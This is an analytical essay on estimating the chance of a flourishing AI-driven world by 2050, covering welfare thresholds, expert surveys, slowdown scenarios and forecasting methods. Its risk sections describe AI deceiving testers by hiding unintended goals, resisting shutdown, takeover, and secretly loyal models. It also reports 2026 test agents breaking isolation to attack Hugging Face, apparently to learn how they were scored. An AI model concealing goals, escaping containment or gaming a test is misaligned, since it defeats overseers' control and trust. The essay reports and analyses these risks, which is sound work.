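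The correction relies on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it was because they like to believe they have made progress. It also can't settle which answer matters. If people always raise their standards as fast as their lives improve, their disappointment is real even if an observer thinks it unreasonable. A definition that ignored this disappointment would let economists say people are flourishing when those people don't feel that they are.

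The case for keeping the ladder in the definition is stronger, because none of the other thresholds would detect loneliness or a lack of purpose. But a flat score alone wouldn't show that the outcome had failed. Surveys of daily feelings can help interpret it, because someone who says how often she felt sad last week doesn't have to imagine the best possible life. In Fors Connolly and colleagues' European data, tripling income is associated with about one extra point out of ten on such a measure. If people in 2050 feel sad less often and remember their old lives as worse, a flat ladder score would mostly reflect higher standards. If they feel sad more often, it would be a warning that the changes that brought longer lives and higher incomes had also made life worse in other ways.

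## Catastrophe, loss of control and concentrated power

Advanced AI could be capable enough to triple incomes and cure major diseases by 2050 without producing a flourishing outcome. People could use it to kill on a huge scale, or AI systems could pursue goals their makers did not intend. Humans could also lose influence gradually as machines take over the work for which governments and companies now depend on people, and a small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. Some of these dangers would show in death rates and incomes by 2050, but others could take away people's control over their societies while incomes stayed high and death rates low.

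### Misuse and unintended goals

A terrorist group might use AI to design a deadly virus. If a tenth of humanity died from it over five years, world life expectancy in those years would fall from about 74 to under 40. The fall could be temporary, as the smaller one during Covid-19 was, so a disaster in the early 2030s would not necessarily make the world miss thresholds measured in 2048 to 2050. In England, real wages rose after the Black Death because workers were scarce. A modern economy that lost so many people might never recover that well, but the definition used here doesn't exclude a world that did. A forecaster should therefore report the chance of such a catastrophe separately.

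Developers can see how an AI system behaves in training but can't reliably tell whether it has goals they didn't intend. A system that has learned to help people and one that has learned to seek high ratings will behave alike while testers are watching. Almost any ambitious goal also gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, fears that a very capable system could recognise that its goals differ from its makers' and conceal this until nobody could stop it (interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

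Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, but his co-authors disagree about the odds. If companies race at nearly full speed, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 10%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). A takeover could kill everyone, or it could leave people healthy and rich but ruled by machines they can't remove, as in Aaronson and Barak's Singularia.

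### Losing control without a disaster

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence even if no AI system ever rebels. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do most of the work, that need shrinks. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens, much as one that lives off oil can. Each step might look sensible, such as a ministry letting AI draft the budget because it makes fewer mistakes. A country that kept people in charge of every decision could fall behind its rivals.

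Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can resist this kind of pressure. Even where they fail, the welfare measures would probably stay high until 2050, because people would be handing decisions to systems that worked well. The harm would come later, if those systems stopped serving people who no longer had a way to object.

Dependence on people also protects societies from dictators, since a coup fails if the soldiers refuse to take part. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that protection. Kokotajlo says nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become dictator of his own country, but superintelligent AI would help in domestic politics as much as in war. A developer could also secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, then sell it to the government.

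Such rulers could still keep people alive and comfortable. China's authoritarian government oversaw the largest fall in poverty on record. But the taxes and dividends that would spread AI's gains to people without capital depend on voters who can demand them. Rulers who needed neither workers nor voters would have little reason to share those gains except generosity or fear of unrest, so life expectancy might rise while median consumption fell short of its threshold.

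| Danger | Welfare measures in 2048–2050 | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Very low during a catastrophe; possibly recovered if it came early | Probably survives |
| AI with unintended goals | Anything from extinction to great comfort | Lost if AI takes over |
| Gradual loss of influence | Probably high | Weakened or lost |
| A small group in power | Health could be high; incomes depend on what the rulers share | Lost for nearly everyone else |

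### How likely forecasters think these outcomes are

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in the ninth wave of its LEAP survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed that many people.

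Smaller disasters seem likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, most probably through errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Such an event could be terrible for its victims but barely change global measures of welfare, since about 60 million people die each year and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output.

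In its latest survey, answered in December 2024, AI Impacts asked about a different event, AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Respondents gave this a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio.

| | LEAP | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
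| Date | By 2050 | None |
| AI progress | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid | No pace assumed: median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Sample | Standing panel of experts, mid-2026 | Researchers who published at six leading AI venues in 2023 |

The two events overlap only partly. LEAP would count a virus that killed a fifth of humanity, but AI Impacts wouldn't if the survivors rebuilt their societies, and only AI Impacts would count a takeover without bloodshed. AI Impacts' respondents could also include events after 2050, which should make their figure higher. LEAP's 5% is a median, so it isn't comparable with the 18.3%, a mean pulled up by a minority of very worried researchers. Across three versions of AI Impacts' question combined, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

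The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The mean therefore rose by only about two percentage points. Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was also 10%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models' training data probably included the survey results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

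Researchers worry about people misusing AI at least as much as about AI itself. In the latest AI Impacts survey, around 70% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools and about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will become authoritarian by 2040. LEAP used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which has a category between democracy and authoritarian rule for countries with badly flawed elections, so a democracy could decay a long way without counting towards the 25%. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian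 states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia.

Another panel gave much higher figures, but its definition of catastrophe was much broader. According to IDM (2026), the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophe from centralised power by 2030 above 10%, even with cost-effective countermeasures. A loss of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy counted as a catastrophe in that survey.

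### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, treats the attack as a real loss of control. That description is fair, since the agents cooperated on something nobody had asked them to do. But OpenAI contained them, and trying to learn how a test is scored is very different from planning to rule people.

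OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But by late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had also released new flagship models. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training for weeks when their own systems misbehaved, but this is weak evidence that they would stop for years while a competitor continued.

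Governments might force them to. LEAP's median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, but Anthropic had already released them, so LEAP did not count the order.

### A good outcome by international agreement

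The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how governments could slow AI down and still reach a very good world. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the US government follows its advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, the lead author, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

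In the scenario, the United States proposes a deal to China in 2029, shortly before companies would have fully automated their own research. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country inspects the other's. Within a year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. New training stops until monitoring devices are in place. Research resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish almost all of it, which lets others catch up and makes it hard to hide a secret loyalty in a model. Progress pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, so that people and AIs can work on making more powerful systems trustworthy. Governments allow superintelligence only from 2040.

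The agreement doesn't require China and the United States to trust each other. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each could quickly seize or destroy the other's if the agreement collapsed. Neither could then gain much by breaking it.

The scenario would probably meet the income threshold for a flourishing outcome well before 2050. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and fees on computing power and robots pay for a dividend. Americans receive $45,000 each that year, while people elsewhere get an average of $1,200. By 2035 the foreign dividend is $9,000 a year, or about $25 a day, which is close to the $28 threshold for median daily consumption even before counting other income. This comparison is rough because the two figures use different price bases. According to a passage of the scenario quoted in Twyman's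 *The Good News*, malnutrition, homelessness and lack of medicine have nearly disappeared by 2036.

It is less clear that people would still be in control. In the scenario, humans hand so much over to AIs in 2040 that they could no longer shut them all down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains that elected leaders would still set day-to-day policy, but AIs would have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. A judge applying the separate question about control might have to class even this success as flourishing without human control.

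Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the scenario's economic argument weak even if one accepts its claims about the technology. Hamamoto reports his doubt that 50% growth in one year is realistic. The exact rate matters little here, because much slower growth would still triple incomes by 2050.

The political objection is harder to answer. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan lets governments see each other's computing power but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Someone who helped write the plan replied in that essay's discussion that open research and mutual deterrence would be a large improvement even if countries settled everything else case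 by case.

Alexander worries that the deal would break down if it lasted too long, as arms control treaties have. It could also come too late. The scenario's negotiations begin in 2029, but Hamamoto reports that in September Kokotajlo saw about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Hamamoto also reports that the authors give the plan or something like it a 3–15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox put the authors' estimate at 5–20%.

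### What slowing down costs by 2050

Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plan with less cautious ones. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates, which assume each approach begins in early 2029. The estimates do not define a "great future" by a date or measured threshold. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers.

| Approach | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
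|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| United States sabotages China's AI and uses the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slowdown through US regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company gives up part of its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Near-full-speed race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Greenblatt (2025) also estimated that caution greatly reduces takeover risk, from 75% with almost no safety effort to 7% under a ten-year cooperative slowdown.

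The safety gained from a slowdown has to be weighed against the time lost before 2050. In Lifland's figures, avoiding a takeover is nearly three times as likely with an international slowdown as with a race. The slowdown would therefore raise the chance of a flourishing outcome by 2050 unless the delay reduced the chance of timely benefits in worlds without a takeover by about two-thirds.

LEAP's figures suggest the opposite. If slower progress cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the chance of avoiding one rises only from 95% to 99%. Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, rapid progress has a 20% chance of bringing timely benefits. Slowing down would then make flourishing by 2050 less likely if it cut that 20% to below about 19%. Since LEAP's event leaves out takeovers without mass death, this calculation understates how much a slowdown could help. The choice still depends mainly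 on how dangerous one thinks rapid progress is. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of AI researchers favoured faster global development over the next five years, 34% favoured slower development and 29% preferred the current pace.

Medicine has the least room for delay. In AI 2040, AI matches top experts in 2035 instead of 2030. If a new treatment takes two years to develop and ten to spread worldwide, work on it has to start by 2036 for it to contribute fully to meeting the health threshold. The pause in 2035 wouldn't stop AI from doing medical research, but researchers would have only about a year to start.

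A slowdown does not have to delay every benefit. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies should use about 10% of their computing power for AI research instead of around half. The rest could go to customers and safety research, so people might get more from existing systems while new ones arrived later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much longer halt, lasting until superintelligence can be developed safely, with no fixed end date. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years. By the thresholds used here, that would probably not be enough for a flourishing outcome by 2050. Alexander points out that waiting also leaves the world exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such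 as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Avoiding catastrophe is not enough

If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 5%, the other 95% includes worlds where AI stalls, where its owners keep the gains, and where people grow somewhat richer but no happier. The world has avoided losing a tenth of its people in every quarter-century since 1820, but its income per person has not tripled in any of them.

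Even with the international slowdown, Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future, which leaves a 30% chance of a future that avoids takeover but isn't great. Weighting all five approaches by the midpoints of the authors' odds gives about a 35% chance of avoiding takeover and an 18% chance of a great future at any date, so about half the futures that avoid takeover aren't great. These totals leave out the remaining tenth of possibilities.

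Subtracting the AI Impacts figure of 10% from 100% may also exclude some outcomes that should count as flourishing. The survey's category of severe disempowerment could include worlds where people live long, rich and satisfied lives under machine rule, and those worlds would meet the welfare thresholds. The remaining 90% still includes all the mediocre outcomes, which should not count.

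## Combining the parts into a probability and revising it

A forecaster can get a rough figure by multiplying the five probabilities in the table, each of which is conditional on everything above it having happened. All five are assumptions that the evidence in the last column makes reasonable, but other values would be reasonable too.

| What has to happen | Assumed probability | Product so far | Earlier evidence |
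|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives by 2040 | 0.50 | 50% | Median date of 2042 for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts survey; about 20% for AGI by 2039 from LEAP's experts |
| No catastrophe or lasting loss of human control | 0.90 | 45% | LEAP's 5% for mass deaths if progress is rapid; AI Impacts' 10% for extinction or disempowerment; far higher takeover odds from the AI Futures Project |
| The world meets the thresholds for median consumption and life expectancy | 0.30 | 13.5% | World income has never tripled in a quarter-century; some growth models allow it; new drugs take years to spread |
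| The gains reach the poorest fifth | 0.50 | about 7% | China's fall in poverty; slow growth in many of the poorest countries |
| The world's ladder score reaches 6.0 | 0.25 | under 2% | A nearly flat score for a decade; studies that link higher incomes to higher satisfaction |

The chance of reaching level 2, where large material gains also reach the poorest fifth, is about 7%. The flourishing outcome (level 3) also requires people to rate their lives higher, which lowers the chance to 1.7%.

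The date of advanced AI is the easiest input to vary because many people have forecast it. A constant 5% chance of arrival each year from 2027 to 2040 would give a total probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.51. LEAP's experts give a much lower probability. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, showed a 77% chance of AGI before 2040. Replacing 0.50 with 0.20 lowers the level 2 result to about 3%, and replacing it with 0.80 raises the result to about 11%.

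That range is too narrow, because people who think advanced AI is more likely by 2040 usually also expect it sooner. An earlier arrival leaves more time for incomes to grow and drugs to reach more people. If the chance of meeting the material thresholds falls to 0.15 for a late arrival and rises to 0.40 for an early one, the range widens to about 1% to 14%.

The world might also reach the thresholds even if advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2040, through ordinary progress, weaker AI or a very fast start in the 2040s. The starting probability based on history was about 5% for the income threshold alone, so 1% for level 2 and 0.2% for level 3 seem fair assumptions. They add 0.5 percentage points to the level 2 result and 0.1 to level 3, for totals of about 7.3% and 1.8%, which answer the dated question. With advanced AI, the chance of level 2 is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 13.5%, so the answer to the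 causal question is 0.50 × (13.5% − 1%), or about 6.3%.

The chain counts only futures in which humans stay in control. Suppose half of the 10% chance of disaster is a bloodless takeover by machines that look after people, and 60% of such takeovers would meet the level 2 thresholds. Someone who doesn't mind whether humans or machines rule would then add 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.60, or 1.5 percentage points, to the estimate.

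### How chains go wrong

In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, and put his chance at 2%. A 50% chance at each stage would give 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him 25%, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats Silver's forecast as a clear case of an error that people are more likely to make when they split a forecast into many stages.

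A low early forecast for Trump may still have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to expect even odds on the last two stages in a world where he had already passed four. A candidate who can do that is probably stronger than he first looked. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main point that forecasters need to multiply conditional probabilities rather than absolute ones.

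People also avoid extreme probabilities. If five steps each have a true probability of 0.95, the chance of all five is 77%. A cautious forecaster who writes 0.85 for each gets 44%, and splitting the steps further would lower her answer again. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's advice not to reason this way at all. That goes too far for a forecast about 2050, because the alternative is a single guess about a world that nobody has experienced. A better safeguard is to estimate part of the chain directly and compare that estimate with the product of its steps. The table implies a 15% chance of level 2 if advanced AI arrives by 2040 without disaster. A forecaster whose direct estimate is 30% should reconsider the separate inputs, because using 30% would double the level 2 result to 13.5%.

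Shared causes make the conditional probabilities hard to judge. Imagine two events that each have a 0.5 chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.25. But suppose that half of all possible worlds have capable governments, which give each event a 0.9 chance, and the other half have poor ones, which give each a 0.1 chance. Each event still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the chance of both is

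0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

If the first event happens, the chance of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82, because the world probably has a capable government.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a formula for a related case in automated reasoning, where two proofs of the same conclusion share an uncertain premise. If the premises are independent, the chance that both proofs hold is the product of the proofs' probabilities divided by the probability of the shared premise. The same arithmetic works for two outcomes that share a cause. Suppose tripling the median income requires cheap robots (0.5) and heavy investment (0.6), and cutting poverty requires the same robots and generous transfers (0.6). Each outcome has a 0.30 chance. Multiplying these chances gives 0.09, which counts the doubt about robots twice. Dividing by 0.5 corrects this and gives 0.18.

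Shared causes can also lower the result. Suppose that in half of possible worlds AI advances fast, with a 0.80 chance of avoiding disaster and a 0.50 chance of meeting the material thresholds. In the other half AI advances slowly, and the chances are 1.00 and 0.10. The averages are 0.90 and 0.30, as in the table, and their product is 0.27. The correct figure is 0.25, because slow worlds are more likely to avoid disaster but less likely to meet the thresholds. The effect is small here but would grow if fast advances were more dangerous.

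*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that an optimist can make the opposite mistake by adding up many routes to success. If five routes to much higher incomes each have a 10% chance and are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one works. But if all five need the same cheap robots, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance could be little more than 10%.

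Vague definitions also raise estimates. If "AI makes the world much richer" replaced the material thresholds, a forecaster might give it 0.60 instead of 0.30. She might then drop the conditions for the poorest fifth and life satisfaction, since a rich world sounds like a good one. Her views about AI would be the same, but her estimate would be 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 27%, which is 16 times the figure for the flourishing outcome.

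### Three forecasters

The next table recalculates the chain for three invented people. The sceptic expects AI to arrive late and bottlenecks to limit its effects. The median expert expects it to arrive between the dates given in the LEAP and AI Impacts surveys. The enthusiast expects very rapid progress, bringing both more danger and more benefit.

| Input | Sceptic of fast AI | Median expert | Enthusiast | Enthusiast's figure divided by sceptic's |
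|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2040 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| No catastrophe or loss of control | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Material thresholds | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Poorest fifth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Level 2 | 0.8% | 3.8% | 25% | 31 |
| Flourishing outcome | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10% | 63 |

The largest source of disagreement is whether advanced AI would meet the material thresholds in time. This result partly reflects the choice of inputs, which are invented, but there is also a general reason to expect it. Someone who gives a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2040 can raise her forecast at most fivefold by becoming certain of its arrival. The chance of meeting the material thresholds could be anything from a few percent to near certainty, so revising it can change her forecast more. Karger and colleagues found something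 similar among economists, who disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

Adding the chance of reaching the thresholds through ordinary progress, without advanced AI, doubles both of the sceptic's results but barely changes the enthusiast's.

People can also agree on the result for opposite reasons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the example of two forecasters in 1997. One sees a 20% chance that the North Korean regime will survive for ten years and a 90% chance that it will get nuclear weapons if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. Both put the chance that the regime survives and gets nuclear weapons at 18%, and neither could tell from that figure that they disagree about both inputs. Forecasters should therefore publish their inputs along with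 the result.

### Combining several forecasts

The three forecasts for the flourishing outcome, rounded, are 0.2%, 0.8% and 10%. The median is 0.8%, and it would be the same if the enthusiast had said 50%. One wild answer therefore can't distort the median much, but a well-informed one can also have little effect on it. The mean is 3.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the enthusiast's forecast.

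The geometric mean of odds lies between them. The odds are 1 to 499, 1 to 124 and 1 to 9. The cube root of 499 × 124 × 9 is about 82, so the combined odds are 1 to 82, or 1.2%. This method gives more weight than the mean does to the difference between 0.2% and 0.8%, a factor of four in the odds.

The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet and colleagues show that the mean of the probabilities is correct when one of several rival accounts applies and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of the odds is correct when, for example, every forecaster is repeating the same evidence. Multiplying the odds without taking a root is correct when forecasters start from even odds and then see independent evidence. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the three methods give 55%, 57% and 63%. All three are above 50%, so checking only whether the combined forecast was on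 the right side of 50% would not distinguish the methods.

An example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows why it matters whether forecasters have independent evidence. Two experts forecast the next toss of a coin whose bias could be anything. Each has seen one toss land heads, so each gives heads a chance of 2/3. If they saw the same toss, 2/3 is also the right combined forecast. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and Laplace's rule gives 3/4. Any average of the two forecasts would still be 2/3, which is too low. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremizing, or moving the average further from 50%.

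Extremizing, which means pushing a combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%, makes little sense for AI in 2050 because experts mostly read the same surveys and test results, and much of their doubt comes from the same historical record. Multiplying the sceptic's odds by the median expert's would give about 1 to 62,000, which is absurd because it counts their shared doubt twice.

The mean suits the three forecasters better than the geometric mean of odds because they hold rival views of how the economy works. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, and each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is the correct forecast. The weights should be explicit. Giving the sceptic 30%, the median expert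 50% and the enthusiast 20% lowers the mean for the flourishing outcome from 3.7% to 2.5%.

Forecasters should combine the three people's final probabilities, not their inputs. Averaging each input across the three people and then multiplying the averages gives only 1.9%, about half the mean of their final probabilities. This figure is lower because the enthusiast is optimistic about arrival, income, poverty and satisfaction together, and averaging the inputs first ignores the link between these beliefs.

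### Signs to watch before 2050

A forecaster can say now what signs she expects to see on the way to a good outcome and how much each would change her estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, suggests two signs that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI independently completing multi-week software projects, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The review expresses doubt that such milestones should automatically trigger policies, because AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed. That objection applies less to beliefs, because a forecaster who has written down how much a sign should change her estimate can't easily explain the sign away later.

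The table starts from the 7% chance of level 2. For each sign, the two assumed probabilities are the chance of seeing it if the world will reach level 2 and the chance if the world won't.

| Date | Sign | If level 2 is coming | If it isn't | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself | 0.95 | 0.80 | 8% | 2% |
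| 2030 | A robot on sale loads the dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | 0.40 | 0.10 | 23% | 5% |
| 2035 | World income per person has grown at least 5% a year for three years | 0.60 | 0.06 | 43% | 3% |
| 2035 | Regulators approve three times as many new drugs a year as in 2025 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 27% | 4% |
| 2040 | Median consumption is at least $16 a day | 0.80 | 0.08 | 43% | 2% |
| 2040 | Fewer than 7% of people live on less than $3.00 a day | 0.80 | 0.20 | 23% | 2% |

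The income sign for 2035 shows how the update works. A 7% chance of level 2 means odds of 7 to 93. The sign has a probability of 0.60 if level 2 is coming and 0.06 if it isn't, so it is ten times as likely in the first case. Seeing it changes the odds to 70 to 93, which is a 43% chance. If growth stays below 5%, the forecaster multiplies 7 by 0.40 and 93 by 0.94, the probabilities of not seeing the sign in each case. The odds become 2.8 to 87.4, or about a 3% chance.

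She can check these numbers for consistency. She expects to see the sign with probability 0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.06, or about 10%. A 10% chance of moving to 43% and a 90% chance of moving to 3% average out to her starting 7%. If the average were higher or lower than 7%, she would be expecting her estimate to move in that direction, and she should move it now.

If AI can complete longer software projects by 2030, the estimate would rise by only one percentage point. AI can already complete some software tasks that take people more than a working day, so a sceptic and an enthusiast would both predict this progress. Their predictions about robots and incomes differ more, so news about those would change the estimate more.

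A forecaster shouldn't apply all these updates in full. Fast income growth and a tripling of drug approvals would both probably follow from the same very capable AI, so the second adds less evidence once she has seen the first. For the flourishing outcome, she should also watch the Cantril ladder. LEAP's median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6, so a score of 5.8 by then would suggest the panel had been too pessimistic.

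Opposing groups of researchers can use the same method. Tetlock and colleagues propose that they choose tests together and state in advance how far each result would change their minds. Independent reviewers would then mark down anyone who backed out without offering a testable reason.

### Scoring a forecast for 2050

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

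Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. In June 2026 AI Digest listed a 64% chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December. That forecast scores (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13, if the question resolves as yes and 0.64², or 0.41, if it resolves as no.

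A single question about 2050 can barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. If the world misses level 2, a forecast of 7% gets a Brier score of 0.0049 and a forecast of 2% gets 0.0004, which is almost the same. If the world reaches level 2, their Brier scores are 0.86 and 0.96. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts more clearly in that case, at 2.7 and 3.9. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it when the greatest danger is giving too low a probability to a rare event that changes everything.

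A larger problem is that forecasters will be scored too late to learn from the result. The data for 2050 will appear in the early 2050s, when many of today's forecasters will have retired. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, whereas someone forecasting a flourishing outcome gets one result, about a quarter of a century later. Long-dated markets can't make up for the missing feedback because they reward accuracy so weakly.

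Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner, but they haven't yet shown whose long-range views to trust. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

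On these questions, forecasters were too cautious about software and too hopeful about equipment that companies had to build. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. A few questions can't establish a rule, but they give some reason to raise the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2040 without raising the chance that it triples incomes by 2050.

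Very few studies have scored forecasts over 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. On nuclear weapons, experts' average Brier score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but they still beat a rule based on hindsight about how often such events had occurred. On borders, experts did no better than educated non-experts, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, the border forecasts would become no better than a 50–50 guess after just over 50 years.

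These results show that 25-year forecasts can be informative, but they give only limited support to forecasts for 2050. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, and admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period. A flourishing outcome would require a break with past trends, which is much harder to foresee. Two findings are still useful. Combining forecasts helped most at 25 years, when simple averaging slightly outperformed a more complex method. Most people who gave at least a 10% chance over five years raised it too little for longer periods. A 10% chance in each five-year period compounds to 41% over 25 years.

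### Who should judge

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just several common vaccines. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted 232 million Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, but when researchers later tried to score it, their two sources disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 or over.

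Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer a question without asking what it means. Some of their own questions failed it. For example, India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so critics could dispute when it became one. The researchers rescored the disputed cases under the other reading. Counting India as a declared power earlier left the five-year scores unchanged, while counting a change in the China-India border worsened the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17. A judge of the 2050 question should likewise score any disputed threshold both ways and publish both results.

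One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which makes him its only judge. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge prevents arguments about who decides, but a judge chosen now might die or lose interest before a question about 2050 resolves.

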